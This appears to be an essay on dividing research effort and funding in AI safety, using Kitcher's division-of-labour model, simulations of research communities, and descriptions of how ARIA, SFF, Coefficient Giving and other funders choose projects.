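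Nanda and colleagues are sceptical of long projects without clear milestones, and when the available proxies are very poor, they usually prefer to wait for more capable models. This advice suits an experimenter better than a mathematician whose proof may take ten years. One commenter proposed an exception: a researcher may continue without a proxy task if she can explain why one would be hard to find and why the work is still worth doing. A member of the team thought this standard was reasonable but hard to meet.

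The mathematician can easily give the first explanation, because nobody has built an agent like hers. For the second, she could argue, as Wentworth would, that her question is a bottleneck for several plans. She could also say which results would make her give up, such as a proof that no agent can meet her definition. If she can't name one, she has no good way to tell whether to stop.

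## Dividing people and money among approaches

Whether the mathematician should continue with her theorem also depends on what other researchers are working on. If two hundred people are building detectors and only three are studying how agents could accept correction, a fourth theorist may add more than another detector builder, even if detectors are the more promising approach.

### Six researchers and two approaches

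The philosopher Philip Kitcher analysed this problem in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). The following example is a simple version of his model. Six researchers want to solve a problem, and either of two approaches would be enough. Approach A has a 50 per cent chance of being sound. Approach B has a 30 per cent chance, independently of A. Even a sound approach needs somebody to make it work, and each researcher on it has a 50 per cent chance of doing so. With n researchers, the chances of success are

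A: 0.5 × (1 − 0.5^n)

B: 0.3 × (1 − 0.5^n)

| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Chance that at least one approach succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 49.2% |
| 5 | 1 | 56.2% |
| 4 | 2 | 58.8% |
| 3 | 3 | 58.5% |
| 2 | 4 | 55.1% |
| 0 | 6 | 29.5% |

If six people each choose the approach more likely to work, they will all work on A and have a 49 per cent chance of success. If two of them worked on B instead, the chance would be 59 per cent. Once five people are working on A, a sixth would raise the chance of success by 0.8 percentage points by joining them, or by 7.7 points by starting on B.

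The researchers can reach the best division without a planner if they choose one at a time and each picks the approach where she would add most, given where the others already are. The first two choose A, the third B, and the next three A, B and A, which puts four on A and two on B. They do fairly well even if they can't see each other's choices. If each rolls a die and works on B when it shows a one or a two, their average chance of success is 56.7 per cent. Most of the improvement comes from some people being willing to work on the less promising approach.

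Kitcher also noticed that selfish researchers may divide themselves sensibly. Suppose each successful approach earns a prize, which its researchers share equally. With all six on A, each expects 8 per cent of a prize, but anyone who moved to B alone would expect 15 per cent. People keep moving until four are on A and two are on B, when nobody gains by switching.

This works less well in AI safety because nobody can yet tell which approach has prevented a catastrophe. Researchers earn grants and attention for results that look good now, so they may crowd into approaches that produce visible results quickly, as Wentworth complains.

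### When spreading out doesn't help

The example assumes that the soundness of B is independent of the soundness of A. Suppose instead that both rely on the same doubtful assumption, so that B can be sound only if A is. Four researchers on A and two on B then have a 48.3 per cent chance of success, slightly lower than if all six worked on A.

At the other extreme, B might be sound only if A isn't. For example, A might be sound only if AI systems gain abilities gradually, and B only if they gain them suddenly. The best division is then three and three, with a 70 per cent chance of success. A funder who wants variety should therefore look for approaches that rely on different assumptions.

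It can also make sense for a large field to put people on ideas that a small one should ignore. If B had a 3 per cent chance of being sound instead of 30, a sixth researcher would add about as much by starting on B as by joining five people on A. But an eleventh would add 0.75 points by starting on B, compared with 0.02 by joining ten people on A.

Some approaches also need a minimum number of people. If neither approach in the example achieved anything with fewer than four researchers, six researchers could support only one, and all six should work on A. A funder who gives twelve agendas half a researcher each may get very little research despite the variety of agendas.

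### Simulated research communities

Kitcher's model assumes that researchers know each approach's odds of success, which real researchers have to discover. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon simulated this process in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2009). They represented possible approaches as points on a map, with height showing how significant the results would be. Simulated scientists moved around the map looking for peaks. "Followers" preferred approaches that others had already tried, and "mavericks" avoided them. Mavericks did much better, and adding a few of them to a population of followers improved the results considerably.

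The philosophers J. McKenzie Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson (2015) identified errors behind Weisberg and Muldoon's conclusions, and argued that deliberately seeking new approaches isn't necessarily the best strategy. They also found reason to doubt that scientists benefit from learning from each other on more rugged maps, where neighbouring approaches can have very different values.

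Johanna Thoma (2015) pointed out that if mavericks are better at everything, the model gives no reason to have followers. She attributed this to implausible modelling choices and built another version in which some scientists explore new areas and others develop what the explorers find. In her version, mixed groups could do best, as long as the scientists could move far enough from their current approach and knew enough about what others were doing.

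In two papers from 2007 and 2010, Kevin Zollman simulated scientists choosing between two methods, one of which is slightly better. Each scientist uses the method that seems better so far and shares her results with her contacts. When all the scientists share results with each other, a few unlucky early trials can lead the whole community to abandon the better method. Less connected communities take longer to agree but end up with the better method more often.

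Suppose a promising method has a 30 per cent chance of failing its first test by bad luck. If one laboratory tests it and four others will give up if they hear it failed, there is a 30 per cent chance that nobody continues. If all five test it before sharing results, they run four additional tests, but the chance that it fails everywhere is only 0.2 per cent.

Zollman's result is also less general than it first seemed. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor (2017) found that limiting communication helps only when learning is hard because there are few researchers, the samples are small or the methods barely differ. Daniel Frey and Dunja Šešelja changed several of Zollman's other assumptions and found that the effect of communication varied greatly with the conditions.

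AI safety researchers face a hard problem with little evidence, which is the case where Zollman's result holds up best. But the simulated scientists all get some feedback about whether their approach works, and safety researchers often don't. The simulations are a reason not to drop an approach after a single failure, though a funder can't use them to decide how many people should work on theory.

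### One plan for the whole field

Some people think AI safety needs more coordination than this, and have proposed that the field agree on one public plan. A short version would list the main problems to solve. Readers could open each problem to see its subproblems, the methods people are trying, and the work nobody is doing. The plan would change whenever enough people agreed on something better.

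Supporters want the plan to be complete enough that AI would be safe if people finished everything in it. If researchers invented a way to get useful work out of any AI system without letting it do harm, somebody would still have to ensure that every developer used it. A technical researcher may assume that policy people will handle this, while the policy people are busy with export controls. One supporter asked roughly thirty people in the field how their work fitted together and found no agreed plan.

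A public plan could also help newcomers, who can't ask the field's leaders what to work on. Even a bad plan might be useful, because everyone could see its weakest part and try to fix it, so supporters would like critics to propose a replacement instead of only listing faults.

That last rule would cause trouble because a researcher can discover that a plan won't work without knowing what would. Even if the plan remains the best one available, that doesn't mean most people should follow it. In Kitcher's example, approach A is the best throughout, but sending everyone to it gives one of the worst results.

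A more basic objection is that researchers disagree about what the problem is. Christiano and Soares, for example, disagree about whether AI systems will suddenly gain abilities that break their good behaviour, and a vote would not settle the question. In many sciences, experiments eventually settle such disputes, but AI safety researchers also disagree about how much experiments on today's models can show about much more capable ones. A plan that both men could accept might be too vague to rule out any project. Following the majority view instead would mean abandoning the approaches that work only if the majority is wrong.

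Supporters would also need to agree on when AI counts as safe. One suggested target, borrowed from air travel, is a one in 14 million chance of extinction per century, but nobody could check whether the risk was that low.

If everybody followed one plan, they would all share its mistakes. Students would learn its assumptions before considering any others, and funders would find it easier to reject projects that didn't fit. Supporters answer that the plan could reserve money for alternatives, or could itself be a period of broad exploration. Either would reduce the risk. But supporters mainly want a plan to show people when their work doesn't fit, and the more projects it allows, the less it can do that.

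#### Imitation or evidence

It can be a good sign when many researchers choose the same approach, although people who worry about shared mistakes sometimes treat it as a bad one. Suppose three researchers each have a 70 per cent chance of recognising which of two equally plausible problems is the right one. If they independently choose the same problem, there is a 93 per cent chance that they are right. If two of them merely copied the third, the chance is still 70 per cent.

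To tell these cases apart, a funder needs to know how each researcher came to the problem. The funder could ask what else she had considered, what she had read and when she found out about the others. Her choice is additional evidence that the problem is worth working on if she reached it from another direction, but if she joined because there was a training programme and a salary, it is evidence of the programme's appeal instead. Moving researchers to something different just to increase variety would be a mistake if they had reached the same problem from different directions.

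#### A shared map

Some of the benefits of a plan don't require agreement on one. In the example with six researchers, people who know the odds and what the others are working on can find the best division themselves. They can learn what others are working on from a public list, and the annual *Shallow review* already provides some of this information. Groups could add which problems they are leaving to other people. For example, a control researcher might write that she is relying on somebody else to get developers to use her method, and find out that nobody is trying to.

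### Safeguarded AI

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tried something close to a central plan within a single programme, Safeguarded AI, which had a budget of £59 million. It began under the programme director David Dalrymple, aiming to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would let another AI system act only when it can prove mathematically that the risk is below an agreed limit.

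Suppose an AI system proposes a new way to balance the supply and demand of electricity. The gatekeeper would need a mathematical model of the grid, a precise statement of what counts as a dangerous failure, and a proof that the proposal keeps the chance of such a failure low enough. ARIA divided the work into three parts:

| Part | What it was for |
|---|---|
| Scaffolding | A language and tools for writing models and safety requirements, and for checking proofs |
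| Machine learning | AI systems that could help write the models and find the proofs |
| Applications | Trials in areas such as energy networks, to show that the method is useful in practice |

The AI systems needed the tools to write proofs in, and people could hardly model anything as complicated as a power grid without the AI systems. The programme is therefore a good example of a plan with necessary parts, in which a funder has to judge the grants together.

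ARIA had planned to follow a small first phase of machine learning work with £18 million for one organisation, but it later dropped the plan. General-purpose AI systems had become much better at mathematics and programming, so a specialised group looked less necessary. ARIA put more emphasis on the tools, which people could use with whatever AI systems were available. Meanwhile, teams working on applications had started to describe their problems precisely enough for a gatekeeper to check.

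The plan still needed the machine learning, but ARIA's funding for it would make less difference than before because AI companies were likely to supply most of it anyway. A programme director who can see all the parts is well placed to notice this and move the money. But if ARIA is wrong about what general systems can do, that mistake will harm both the tools and the applications.

### Averages and enthusiasts

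Most philanthropic funders don't have one technical goal like ARIA's, so they need another way to choose among very different projects. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Our grantmaking process* describes a scoring system in which one grantmaker studies each application and scores it from −5 to +5. Other fund managers read the assessment and may add their own scores. The fund approves the grant if the average is above a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3, and then checks matters such as compliance with charity law.

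The grantmakers prefer applicants with a clear theory of change, but they will fund a vaguer proposal if it seems good enough. They also consider the applicant's track record and how well the applicant could use more money, since a researcher who spends $100,000 well may have no good use for millions. The grantmakers accept a high risk of failure when success would be very valuable, but they reject projects with too high a chance of doing serious harm, for example by speeding up AI progress or by making a dangerous system look safe.

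They also weigh what they would learn from a grant. When members of the team ran grants for another fund, they paid Robert Miles to make videos explaining AI safety, partly to find out whether such videos were worthwhile, which other funders doubted at the time. They now consider it one of their better grants and have kept funding him.

Averaging managers' scores favours projects that nobody dislikes. Suppose a project needs an average of at least 2.5 to get funded. A project that three managers score 3, 3 and 3 gets funded. Another with scores of 5, 1 and 1 averages 2.3 and gets nothing, even if the manager who gave it a 5 is the only one who understands it.

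The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a system in which one enthusiastic recommender can be enough to get an applicant funded. Twelve recommenders advised Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, on $34.3 million in grants. Each recommender stated how valuable another dollar would be to each applicant, and how this value would fall as the applicant received more. As the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) explained for an earlier round, an algorithm then goes through the recommenders in turn, giving each one's next portion of money to the applicant that recommender values most at that point.

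Suppose Ann and Ben have $600,000 to divide among three projects. They give these values to each project's first, second and third $100,000:

| Project | Ann's values | Ben's values |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | 10, 8, 6 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Test | 9, 7, 5 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Theorem | 0, 0, 0 | 10, 6, 4 |

1. Ann gives $100,000 to the detector, which she values at 10.
2. Ben gives $100,000 to the theorem, which he also values at 10.
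3. Ann would value more money for the detector at 8, so she chooses the test, at 9.
4. Ben values the theorem's second $100,000 at 6, and chooses it again.
5. Ann returns to the detector, at 8.
6. Ben returns to the theorem, at 4.

The theorem gets $300,000, the detector $200,000 and the test $100,000, although Ann thinks the theorem is worthless. If the recommenders averaged their values and funded the six highest averages, the detector would get $300,000, the test $200,000 and the theorem $100,000. In the real process, the recommenders discuss their values and can change them. Tallinn also states how much he values giving each recommender another dollar to allocate, so some control more money than others. He can also adjust the final amounts.

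This protects unusual projects, but it exposes the fund to the optimiser's curse, because the most enthusiastic of twelve recommenders may be the one who has overrated the project most. In 2025, at least two recommenders publicly objected to a $667,000 recommendation for Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, but it stayed on the list.

The fund has some protection against this. Almost $10 million of the 2025 recommendations were pledges to match outside donations, so those applicants also had to convince other donors. For example, $1.4 million of the $1.6 million for MIRI depended on outside donations.

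The round also shows how much the choice of recommenders can matter. Six of them sat on a Main Track and three each on tracks concerned with freedom and fairness:

| Applicant | Main | Freedom | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 |
| SecureDNA | $1,423,000 | $77,000 | $0 |
| PIBBSS, which supports research on intelligent behaviour | $12,000 | $1,002,000 | $0 |
| GovAI | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 |

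These figures exaggerate the disagreement. A recommender may like an applicant but give it nothing because somebody else has already provided enough. Two of the Main Track's recommenders, Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, also lead MIRI, so a conflict of interest could explain some of the difference in MIRI's case. Still, an applicant would be wise not to read too much into one group's rejection.

A funder can also divide money into separate tracks, which lets it guarantee each subject some funding before seeing any applications. For the main round of 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned $10 million to $20 million for the Main Track and $2 million to $4 million for each of the other two. The amounts allocated can differ greatly from the plan. The previous year's budget for the Freedom Track was also $2 million to $4 million, but its three recommenders allocated $14 million, almost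 as much as the six on the Main Track.

### Calls for proposals

Coefficient Giving influences the division of research at an earlier stage, by telling people what it would like to fund. In February 2025, when it was called Open Philanthropy, it invited proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million. Applicants first submitted a statement of up to 300 words. Most of the areas were fairly specific, such as ways to test whether a model hides its abilities, but the funder also asked for new long-shot approaches to aligning superintelligent AI. In its AI governance call, *Request for proposals*, it listed both eligible and ineligible subjects, and considered training programmes and general support for organisations as well as research.

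A list like this can fill gaps quickly, but it can also make the whole field resemble the funder's opinions, because researchers who need a salary have a reason to choose topics on the list. This matters more for Coefficient Giving than for any other funder, since it expects to provide over half of the 2026 money in Manifund's table of funders. The open category for long shots helps only if the staff who read the proposals can recognise good ideas they would never have thought of themselves.

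A staff member at a funder asked 47 experienced people whether funding better measurements of what language models can do would do more harm than good, before the funder launched two calls for proposals on the topic in 2023. Of the 30 who answered, 25 were positive about the work or leaned that way, one leaned negative, and four had no idea. The question was sensible, since better measurements might also attract investment in AI. But the survey wasn't anonymous, and the person asking had a lot of influence over grants in the field, so some people may have been reluctant to object.

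The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project invites specialists from many fields, including complexity theory, economics, cognitive science and machine learning. The institute's researchers sketch an argument that some AI system would be safe, look for gaps in it, and turn them into problems that others can work on separately. A mathematician can then work on a question about debate between AI systems without first forming a view on AI safety as a whole. The project funded about 60 proposals from eight countries in its first round.

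Like ARIA, the institute starts from the goal and works backward, but some of its grants can be useful even if others fail. A proof about debate could support one safety argument while a study of monitoring supports another. The drawback is that there may be nobody responsible for combining the results. ARIA's programme director has that job, and can end one part of the programme when the other parts no longer depend on it.

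Smaller funders often look for work that the larger ones miss. The Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant* covers four approaches that the institute considers underexplored, including neurotechnology. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' joint body, has a narrower aim for its *AI Safety Fund* and will spend the remaining money on small, well-defined projects that address urgent bottlenecks. Gavin Leech of Arb Research, one of three named reviewers for Manifund's 2026 grant round, *grantmaking ai*, asks for critiques and "weird maybe-cool ideas", among other things.

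Funders who can't see each other's plans may all fill the same gap. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) reduces this problem by showing other donors what the fund's recommenders would have funded with a larger budget. Donors who trust the recommenders can fund what Jaan Tallinn's money didn't cover, and others can look for applicants the recommenders missed.

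### Screening 300 ideas in 100 hours

Someone deciding which projects to start may have hundreds of ideas to compare and no applications to read. In 2023, three researchers at Rethink Priorities spent a total of about 100 hours screening about 300 ideas for projects to reduce existential risk. About four fifths of the ideas came from outside the team.

The researchers first spent about two minutes scoring each idea on a weighted list of factors such as potential impact, cost and the risk of doing harm. At that speed, one person can go through the whole list in ten hours. They asked one or two trusted people in each field to look at the top ideas. One researcher then spent about half an hour on each of the best 30, and another checked the reasoning. Finally, the team published 20 ideas and named five that seemed especially promising, including better information security at AI companies and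 help for capabilities researchers who want to move into safety.

To judge potential impact, they asked how much good a project would do if its team carried it out better than about 90% of teams would. This is close to Shlegeris's best-case question, and it makes sense for a team that expects most of its impact to come from a few great successes. But it favours ideas that only an exceptional founder could make work. They warned that their enthusiasm for any idea depended heavily on who would carry it out.

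The researchers knew that such fast scores are very rough. Based on their previous round, they estimated a 40 per cent chance that they would drop any given idea after another five to ten hours of research. They also kept the scores private because they thought readers would take a ranked list from a respected organisation too seriously.

Even so, the screening saved a great deal of time. Spending five hours on each of the 300 ideas would have taken 1,500 hours. Spending five hours on each of the top five would take 25, and the team could expect three of them to survive. If each idea's chance of surviving were independent of the others, the chance of losing all five would be only 1 per cent. But the same three people chose the ideas, so one shared misjudgement could easily cause several to fail.

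A quick ranking can also soon go out of date. One of the five favourites was helping AI companies coordinate on safety. Soon after the list appeared, several of those companies announced the Frontier Model Forum, and the team said the idea had probably become less neglected and harder to make progress on.

The choice of ideas that reach the list matters as much as the scores, because no scoring method can select an idea that nobody submitted. About 40 per cent of the 300 ideas were about AI and only 15 per cent about biological risks, mainly because the team knew more people who could suggest AI projects.

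The team also expected that some of the ideas it left out were much better than it had thought. It could estimate how many by picking ten at random and studying each for five hours, which would take half as long as the original screening. If even one in ten were as good as the ideas that survive closer study, the 280 or so unpublished ideas would include about 28 good ones, compared with about 12 among the 20 it published.
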